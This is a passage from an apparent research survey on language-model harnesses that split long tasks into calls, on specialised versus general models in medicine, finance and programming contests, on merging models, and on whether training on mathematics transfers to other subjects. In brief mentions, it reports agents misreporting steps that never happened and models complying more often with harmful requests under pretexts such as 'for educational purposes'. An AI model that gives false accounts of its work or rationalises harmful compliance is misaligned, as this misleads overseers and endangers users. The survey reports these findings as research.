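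The root began by printing the first 500 characters to see the layout. It wrote code to strip out dates and user names, leaving the questions, and tried a labelling prompt on five of them. It then split the questions into batches of up to 20, sent each of the 319 batches to a separate call for labelling, and added up the results in code. The totals were 1,442 for "human being" and 568 for "entity". Six questions had come back labelled "country", which was not one of the allowed labels, so the root made one more call to check the labelling and counted those six as places. Its answer, "more common", was correct. This took seven turns and 321 calls.

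Each call labelled a short list drawn from the 6,374 questions, a task the model could already do. During training, the same model had written much the same program for 787 questions, using 41 calls. With eight times as many questions, the same loop ran for longer.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe such a task as "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call gets an input the model can handle reliably, even if the task as a whole is unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Khattab had proposed this explanation in a July 2026 post. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, they make the broader claim that people underestimate language models because they use them badly. In *RLM Code*, shashikant86, who develops software for running RLMs, cautions that no harness can guarantee that a call will look familiar, because that also depends on the model and its training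 data.

The November paper expresses the idea as a lower bound:

J_new ≥ R_max − ε_train − R_max·ε_H − ε_L

J_new is the average reward on the new tasks and R_max is the highest possible reward. ε_train is how far the system falls short on its training tasks, ε_H is how much the root's choice of actions changes when the task changes, and ε_L is how much the results of the same actions change. If R_max is 1 and the three errors are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the system will average at least 0.75 on the new tasks. The bound holds for any two sets of tasks but is useful only if both kinds of change are small, and developers have to test whether they are by experiment.

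Even without special training, the harness helped GPT-5. Its score rose from 44 to 56 on the question-labelling test, and from 0.1 to 58 on a harder version where the task was to find every pair of users who met certain conditions. When the root could run code but not call other models, the scores were 36 and 43.9. The calls matter most when the work involves judging meaning, because code alone can't determine what a question is about. The calls added little when the task was to find an answer among a thousand documents. The code-only version scored 88, the full RLM 91.3, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file 94.

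### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They did this with the plain model, with a model that could use code but not call other models, and with the full RLM. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, before and after training. The last two rows show results on subjects that were not in the training but suit a similar strategy.

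| Test | Plain model | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following links in a graph | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Labelling and counting questions | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Listing pairs of users | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Picking the best answer | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| Labelling spam messages | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.04 | 0.36 → 0.56 |
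| Finding related mathematics problems | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.30 |

Before training, the harness gave this model little or no advantage on most of these tests. The benefit came from training the model to use it. The plain model's reward also rose during training, often higher than the RLM's, but most of that improvement did not carry over to longer inputs.

Most of these tests had 50 examples or fewer, and the team trained with one random seed and reported the best version from each run, so a gap of a few points means little. A rise from 0.18 to 0.75, though, is hard to explain by chance. The comparison on the longest inputs is less informative because they ran to millions of tokens, far more than the plain model could process.

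Work from outside the team offers some support. Ben Burtenshaw trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on lists of 32,000 tokens and saw the skill carry over to lists of 256,000 tokens and to 128,000 tokens of spam messages. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) describes this without giving scores, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

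### When the familiar strategy is the wrong one

If training teaches a model to reuse a strategy, the model may also reuse it where it doesn't work. The November paper gives an example from Pi, a coding harness in which the model sends requests to helpers one at a time. On the 787-question list, the model asked a helper to count the lines labelled "numeric value", then those labelled "description and abstract concept". It got 12 and 1, answered that "numeric value" was more common, and received full marks. On the list eight times as long, it sent the same two requests, got the same counts and gave the same answer, which was wrong.

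Counts of 12 and 1 were almost certainly wrong for the short list too. The training seems to have rewarded a lucky guess, which is a danger when the only possible answers are "more" and "less". The two attempts were 92 per cent alike by the team's measure, so similar high-level behaviour is weak evidence that the underlying work is correct.

Hurley, who works at Braintrust, which makes software for monitoring AI agents, looked for the same problem in an RLM. The test used pairs of tasks on the same emails. In the first task of each pair, the model counted emails with a certain property, so it could safely add the counts from separate chunks. In the second, it counted distinct senders, who could appear in more than one chunk. If Alice and Bob write in the first chunk, and Alice, Bob and Carol in the second, adding gives five senders instead of three. Hurley predicted that a model trained in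 the RLM harness would add counts more often than the untrained model, and so do worse on the second task.

The measure was the trained model's gain or loss on counting people, minus its gain or loss on counting emails:

I = (trained − untrained, people) − (trained − untrained, emails)

A negative value would fit the prediction. With 13 pairs of tasks, the result was −0.08 with one random seed and −0.46 with another. The second figure passed every numerical threshold that Hurley had set in advance, but most of it came from the trained model getting better at counting emails, from 46 to 85 per cent, rather than from double-counting people. The two models double-counted people equally often, twice each with one seed and once each with the other.

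The predicted failure did not appear, but the test was too small to rule it out. The second seed alone would have given a striking result. Earlier versions of the test were too hard or too easy to reveal a difference. Hurley also did not check whether the trained model approached the two tasks in the same way, which the prediction assumes.

A harness can also split a task too finely. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* separates the two things a harness does, dividing a task into sub-goals and steering the model's actions. More of either can improve individual steps but make the model less likely to finish the task. The failures include needless subdivision, ruling out useful actions too early, and reporting steps that never happened. In tests with terminal agents, which work by typing commands, a harness that specified only the first steps could succeed more often than one that specified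 the whole procedure.

Letting the helpers call further helpers has had mixed results as well. GPT-5's score for listing pairs of users rose from 58 to 76 as the allowed depth increased from one level to three. But in Wang (2026), the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 were less accurate with two levels than with one. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

### Who finds the strategy

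Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab also tested their trained models on eight harder benchmarks that did not share a strategy with the training tasks, and the training helped much less there. It raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average in the RLM harness from 15.3 to 22.3, but the same model averaged 22.6 with no harness and no extra training. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained much more from the harness itself, averaging 46.1 with it and 30.5 without, and training on short tasks added only 2.4 points. When the older model was trained on about 18 kinds of task, it scored 31.6 on six of the benchmarks, compared with 27.1 after training on the original six tasks. More variety helped somewhat, but nothing suggests that the models had learned a general skill of breaking problems down.

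The team made more progress by deciding which strategies to teach. For each benchmark, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 some separate examples and a few of the model's attempts, and asked it to work out a program that would solve tasks of that type. Opus then built artificial tasks that had different content but could be solved by the same program. For questions that require searching through web documents, it invented an encyclopedia with 1,000 towns and thousands of people. The calls that would normally read the documents returned prepared answers instead, because the team wanted to train only the root.

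After supervised fine-tuning on about 9,500 examples from these artificial tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it needed about a third as many turns. Its score on one long-document benchmark rose from 51.4 to 82.0, but its score on the web search benchmark hardly changed.

This is a form of training on every task that matters, except that the training now has to cover each strategy rather than each task. That could save a great deal of work, since one strategy can serve lists of any length on many subjects. But a person or another model still has to study each new kind of task and identify a strategy before training can start.

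Harvey, a legal technology company, reported large gains from the same kind of harness in *post training rlm agents for m and a diligence*, where models review the documents that a company opens to a prospective buyer. Across seven models, the share of marking criteria met rose by an average of 39.1 percentage points with the harness. Reinforcement learning then raised one model's score from 29.9 to 63.0 per cent on 50 sets of documents kept out of training. Those sets were new examples of the kind of work the model had trained on, so they do not test whether the skill would transfer to other legal work.

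The strategies do not combine automatically either. The November paper took 87 problems that the newly trained model solved 97.5 per cent of the time and chained them in groups of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next problem. At that success rate, the model would have finished about 90 per cent of the chains, but it finished 55.2 per cent. The model worked through all four problems in one session, so it had an ever longer history to read, which is the difficulty the harness was meant to remove.

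Telling the model to hand over to a fresh copy of itself after each problem lowered the rate to 47.2 per cent. The rate rose to 77.5 per cent only after further training on artificial chains of simple jobs, such as adding up entries in a ledger. The same training lowered the original Qwen model's rate from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent; that model had not learned the individual strategies.

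## Specialised models against general ones: medicine, finance and programming contests

Some developers go further than teaching a model one strategy for each kind of task and train it for a whole field, such as medicine or finance. In several well-known comparisons, general models beat these specialised ones in their own fields, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill in a field comes from practice in it. However, the models usually also differed in size, age and prompting.

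### Med-PaLM 2, BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of Google's general model PaLM 2. Google fine-tuned it on 193,000 multiple-choice medical questions and 64 examples of longer answers. The main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model wrote 11 explanations with answers. It then read all 11 and wrote an improved answer, repeating this step 33 times, and gave the most common result. This raised its score from 79.7 per cent to 85.4 per cent. A version fine-tuned only on MedQA reached 86.5 per cent.

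Microsoft tried to beat that score using GPT-4 without further training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the method, Medprompt, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* GPT-4 first answered MedQA's training questions, writing out its reasoning, and the team discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer. For each test question, a program then found the five most similar training questions and put them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 answered each test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the team took the most common answer as final.

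| System | MedQA (% right) |
|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five examples in the prompt | 79.7 |
| GPT-4, five examples in the prompt | 81.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2, best result | 86.5 |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.2 |

Written reasoning added the most, 3.4 points. The similar examples and the reshuffled votes added about 2.2 points each. The method isn't specific to medicine. On eight other sets of exam questions, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, it raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt, about as much as on the medical tests.

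This comparison is weaker evidence against specialist training than it looks. The two teams started from different base models, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data. Neither team fine-tuned GPT-4 on medical questions or ran Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, so we can't separate the effect of the training from that of the base model. Some of the test questions may also have been in GPT-4's pre-training data. Microsoft checked for memorised questions and found none, but its check can't rule this out.

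Medprompt did not use fine-tuning, but it still relied on thousands of medical practice questions. Microsoft took its worked examples from MedQA's training questions and put them in GPT-4's prompt, whereas Google had trained its model on those questions. Medprompt also needed the official answers to filter GPT-4's reasoning.

Finance followed a similar pattern in 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on text that was about half financial documents, many from Bloomberg's own archives. It beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) then compared its published scores with GPT-4's. On questions that required arithmetic on company reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43. BloombergGPT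 was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations. GPT-4 was a newer model, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly general models overtook BloombergGPT than of the value of training on financial text.

### Medical models in 2026

A cleaner test is to compare a medical model with the general model it was built on. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on a collection of medical benchmarks and gave each a win rate averaged over its comparisons with the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its base model, Gemma 3. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 0.378 and Gemma 3 scored 0.321. Baichuan-M3, a Chinese medical model, scored slightly below its base model on questions with checkable answers, but above it on open-ended ones, by 0.568 to 0.516.

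General models still scored highest, with Gemini 3 Pro leading on checkable questions and GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones. Medical training usually helps a given model, but switching to a stronger general model can help more. Warner and colleagues expect medical training to improve the strongest models too, but did not test this.

The benefit may also be limited to material similar to the training data. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), neither of the MedGemma versions tested beat plain Gemma 3 on photographs of real wounds. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models were often better on the kinds of medical image they had trained on, but had trouble with rare kinds.

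Doctors mostly use finished products, and two studies of these products have conflicting results. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general chatbots with two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI assistant. *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini got 97.4 per cent of the licensing-exam questions right and OpenEvidence got 89.6 per cent. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0 per cent and OpenEvidence 62.6 per cent. The general models also did better on real questions from doctors.

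*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

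The first study took its real questions from users of an organisation's ChatGPT system and the second from users of OpenEvidence, so each side won on questions that people had chosen to ask it. That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations, and still reached opposite results. They also marked answers differently. The first study scored each answer separately against fixed criteria, while the second had specialists choose the better of two answers.

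Both studies have other weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the second study's survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter of the pair, and longer answers tended to do better on accuracy. In the first study, only 12 physicians, all from one institution, marked the real questions, and a reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* found "fundamental flaws" in the first submitted version. OpenEvidence's results reflect how it finds and cites sources as well as its training. Spichak, who reported on the dispute for a medical journal, points out that there is little evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

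### Programming contests

Programming allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI built both the specialist and its more general successor. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, from o1, a general reasoning model. To enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and built a procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

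Each olympiad problem has several subtasks that earn separate points, and the system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs. The system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs, since they were probably versions of the same solution. It ranked the groups using the contest's public tests, the model's own tests and a learned scoring function, with weights OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted the best candidates for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and dropped a subtask once it had full marks.

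With the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions and used no selection, so that the contest's own marking identified the best programs, the score was 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had already written much better programs than the ones it submitted under the official limit, but its elaborate selection procedure failed to identify them and recovered only about a quarter of the gap between 156 and 362.

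OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model that had much more reinforcement learning and no contest-specific strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64 points within the official limit. During training, o3 had learned to do part of what the engineers had built by hand. It often wrote a simple, slow program to check the outputs of a faster one.

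Extra training on code raised o1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 1,673 to 1,807, and the hand-built selection procedure raised it further to 2,214. o3 reached 2,724 without that procedure. However, o3 is "general" only in a relative sense, because it had also trained heavily on code.

Later contests followed the same pattern. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 informatics olympiad without training a model for it. Its best model there had earned gold at that year's mathematical olympiad. In September 2025 OpenAI solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that the company had used general-purpose models, with no contest-specific training or harness, and that their first answer was correct for 11 of the problems.

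Hand-built search can still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a method much like o1-ioi's, which groups candidate solutions, ranks them and submits them in rotation. With it, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad problems.

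### When a small specialist is enough

Most paid work is less varied than olympiad problems. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that an agent's calls to a language model are mainly narrow and repetitive, such as extracting fields from a form or writing a command in a fixed format. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A small model also answers faster, takes only hours to fine-tune, and can run on a firm's own machines, which keeps private data there. The monthly expense sheets described earlier would suit a small model well.

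The paper suggests starting with a large model and recording its calls. The developer then groups the calls by task, fine-tunes a small model for each common group, and keeps the large model for everything else. The paper estimates that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the calls in three open-source agents, but the replacements were not built. The plan assumes that future work will resemble the recorded calls. A new kind of request still needs the large model, and the system has to recognise it as new.

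The medical results support part of this argument. In *Medmarks*, the 32-billion-parameter specialist Baichuan-M2 beat several much larger general models. But Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of similar size, slightly outscored it on questions with checkable answers, so a specialist may need replacing often. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the small specialist MedGemma 27B nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap general model, but both did poorly, scoring 5.9 and 6.4 per cent against 39.2 for GPT-5.2.

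### Combining specialists

A developer with several specialists can try to merge them into one model. This works most simply when all of them started as copies of the same model. If θ₀ stands for the weights of that model, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of two specialists, the merged weights are

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

Each difference in brackets is called a task vector, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each to add. Suppose a model has only three weights, (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Training on mathematics changes them to (1.4, 2.0, 0.9), and training on code instead changes them to (1.0, 1.7, 0.2). The task vectors are (0.4, 0, 0.4) and (0, −0.3, −0.3). If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the merged weights are (1.4, 1.7, 0.6).

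The first two weights keep the full change from the specialist that altered them. The third is a compromise, because the two kinds of training moved it in opposite directions. A method called Ties-merging drops small changes, then keeps only the changes in the stronger direction for each weight. It would set the third weight to 0.9, which favours mathematics.

The alternative is to train one model on everything at once. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use together. They trained five other copies on one field each, then combined them in several ways, including merging their weights and distillation. In distillation, a new copy writes its own answers and learns to match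 the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives each token.

| Test | Before | Specialist in that field | Ties-merging | Distillation | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
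| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The combined models mostly matched the specialists and sometimes beat them, so the fields interfered little with each other. The three methods in the table averaged between 61.0 and 61.6 across all nine benchmarks. Simply averaging the five specialists' weights gave 53.7. Joint training took 58.3 per cent of the computing time needed to train the specialists and distil them.

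But joint training damaged an ability that these benchmarks don't measure. The team had each model read its own reasoning and judge whether the answer was right. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 83.3 on this test. The merged model averaged 82.3, but the jointly trained model averaged only 58.1. That would be a serious loss for an agent that has to decide which of its own attempts to keep.

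*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), from Tencent, reports that training a model only on web search made it worse at mathematics, science and logic. To fix this, the team trained separate specialist models in those subjects and in coding, and distilled them into the search model while continuing to train it on search. The resulting model kept its search skill and did better than the original on general tests.

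Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, also found conflict between fields. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following, then open-ended chat, then mathematics. The model's instruction-following score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the first stage, then fell to 36.7 by the end, losing about a fifth of the gain. Training on all three together gave a slightly lower overall average than training in sequence.

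Their remedy uses task vectors during training instead of afterwards. At the end of each stage, the method records the main directions in which the weights changed. It then splits every later update into three parts and rescales them:

new update = unrelated part + 1.2 × part along earlier changes + 0.2 × part against earlier changes

The model can still learn in new directions, but it undoes less of what it learned before. The final instruction-following score was 38.1, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 50.7. Only about half of that rise came from rescaling the updates, and the rest came from a better reward model for chat.

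The two papers may differ because they chose different fields. Four of the five fields in *To Mix or To Merge* reward exact reasoning or correct use of tools, and the fifth has rules that a program can check. *CARE-RL* included creative writing and other chat, where the reward comes from a learned judge. After the chat stage, the model's average mathematics score fell from 52.7 to 48.1. Both papers used small models, and larger ones may have more room to keep such skills apart.

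## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

If training a model on mathematics also made it better at law or medicine, developers would not have to train it separately in each field. Mathematics is well suited to training because problems are plentiful and a program can check the answers. Several teams have trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects, with conflicting results. Their work has also contributed to a dispute about whether such training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

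### One update, step by step

Most of the studies below carry out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42, and the model writes four solutions that end in 42, 36, 48 and 40. A program compares each final answer with 42 and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then scores each solution against the average of its group:

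A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

r_i is the reward for solution i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the four rewards, and A_i is the solution's "advantage". The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the right solution more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so an unnecessary step in the right solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. But over thousands of problems, steps that tend to lead to right answers should be reinforced the most.

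A further rule keeps one batch of problems from changing the model too much. For each token, training raises the quantity

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in the right solution that started with a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36.

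Comparing each solution with its group makes rare successes count for more. If three of the four had been right, each correct solution would have received only +0.58. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. In the experiment by Clay and colleagues, the small model that never learned its film quotation had much the same problem.

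### Gains inside and outside the field

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and a third group that included law, medicine and finance. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields, and two coding models from the same family account for all of the average gain. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in both. The 18 models also differed in their training data and algorithms, so the survey can't show what caused these results.

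The team's own training runs are more informative. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two fields. It improved at programming but did worse on the tests that included law and medicine. The copy trained on other subjects got better at mathematics and worse at the tests closest to its own training.

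Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two fields require similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while legal and medical questions may have little in common. This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on results from one small model. When the team repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling.

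Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much broader transfer. They compared more than 20 open reasoning models using what they call a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A model whose mathematics scores rise by half and whose other scores rise by a tenth has an index of 20. A negative index means that the other scores fell. Models trained with reinforcement learning had higher indices than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whatever their size or family. But the index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. Two SFT models had almost the same average on other reasoning tests, 45.2 and 45.3, but their indices were 741.5 and 68.6 because the first had improved much less at mathematics.

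Huan and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions, after removing those with wrong answers. They trained another with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
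|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at competition mathematics, but the SFT copy became worse than the base model at programming, following instructions and conversation. The team also asked both copies to write a resignation email. The SFT copy ranked 158 tokens in its response differently than the base model would have, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The reinforcement-learning copy's response had 14 such tokens.

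### Whose solutions the model trains on

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues attributed the difference to the training method, arguing that gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other subjects while SFT causes forgetting. But the SFT copy had also learned from another model's solutions, whereas the other copy had learned from its own. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead identifies on-policy training, meaning training on the model's own outputs, as the key to transfer, whether the method is reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

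If this is right, a model that imitates its own correct solutions should keep most of its general skills. Those solutions were already fairly likely, so making them more likely doesn't have to change much else. Another model's solution contains many wording choices unrelated to mathematics, and SFT pushes the model towards all of them. The team's measurements on instruction-following prompts fit this account. The KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.019 for the reinforcement-learning copy and 0.283 for one of the SFT copies.

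Off-policy training, which uses text from another source, can also transfer if it continues long enough. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger Qwen model. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, little better at programming or science, and worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues found. After eight passes, it beat its starting scores in all four areas. Programming rose from 37.5 to 55.1, science from 44.1 to 63.3 and instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9.

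Repetition seems to have mattered more than the amount of training. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9, while one pass through 20,000 examples, with the same number of updates, gave 46.8. Early in training, the model's answers were very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later they became shorter and more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This raised its score in competition mathematics from 14.7 to 41.7 and in science from 44.1 to 53.0. Training on real mathematics problems with only the final solutions, without the long reasoning, gave scores of 17.0 and 48.3, respectively. Countdown has almost no subject matter to learn, so the gains probably came from the habit of trying something, checking it and going back. Weaker models learned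 little except to write long answers.

The same habits also led models to comply with harmful requests more often after training on long reasoning, sometimes with justifications such as "for educational purposes". Low-quality data also hurt performance, and one public set of mathematics solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's programming score from 37.5 to 20.4.

On-policy training therefore looks like a gentler way to achieve transfer, but transfer doesn't require it. A comparison with SFT after one pass through the training data, like the one Ren and colleagues repeated, can make the difference look larger than it would be after longer training.

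### Practising on chat instead

Studies that compare RLVR with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually change both the problems and the source of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems, questions from a mixture of subjects or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was never given a correct answer. The table shows some of the results.

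| Test | Base model | Mathematics, verifier | Mathematics, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024–2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 |

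Training on chat improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. Training on mathematics improved chat, but by much less. Training on more data with a verifier did not close the gap. Another team's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many mixed-subject questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward clearer or more helpful writing, whereas a reward model may reward correct reasoning as well as good prose, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

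The chat scores came from another language model acting as judge. A second judge gave much lower scores but still put the chat-trained model well ahead.

Training on only 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the improvement in both mathematics, where the model reached 76.4, and programming, where it reached 83.5. A thousand conversations seem unlikely to teach a model to program, so the training probably brought out an ability the model already had, much as OpenAI suggested about InstructGPT.

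### Why the studies disagree

All three reinforcement-learning studies found that training on mathematics can help with programming. Their results differ on other subjects, partly because they tested different ones. Hu and colleagues used law, medicine and finance, while Huan and colleagues used conversation and following instructions. But even on the same science test, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score by 15 points in Huan and colleagues' experiment and left it unchanged at 43.4 in Yin and colleagues'. Yin and colleagues used a smaller model and much less data, and limited solutions to 3,072 tokens during training.

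The starting model may matter more. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues mainly trained base models, which can fail a test because they don't answer in the expected way. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 on the planning test before training and 68.6 after SFT on mathematics. The model more likely learned to work through a question and finish with a usable answer than to plan. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues studied had already learned to answer this way in earlier post-training, so they had less to gain.

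Yin and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned to format its answers. On MATH500, the base model failed only 1.8 per cent of problems because of bad formatting, and training on chat cut its reasoning errors from 26.6 to 20.0 per cent. These results rule out formatting as the main reason for the gain in mathematics, but not for the larger gains in programming.

So the first stretch of reinforcement learning on a base model may help almost everywhere, while further training on a finished model helps mainly in the field it covers. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened as training went on, which is consistent with this. Their Llama model is an exception, because it had already gone through post-training and still improved slightly outside mathematics. A direct test would give a base model and its finished version the same training,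 then evaluate both on the same wide range of tests.

### Whether RLVR teaches new skills

A trained model may give more right answers only because it now does reliably what the base model did occasionally. To find out, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. A model's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

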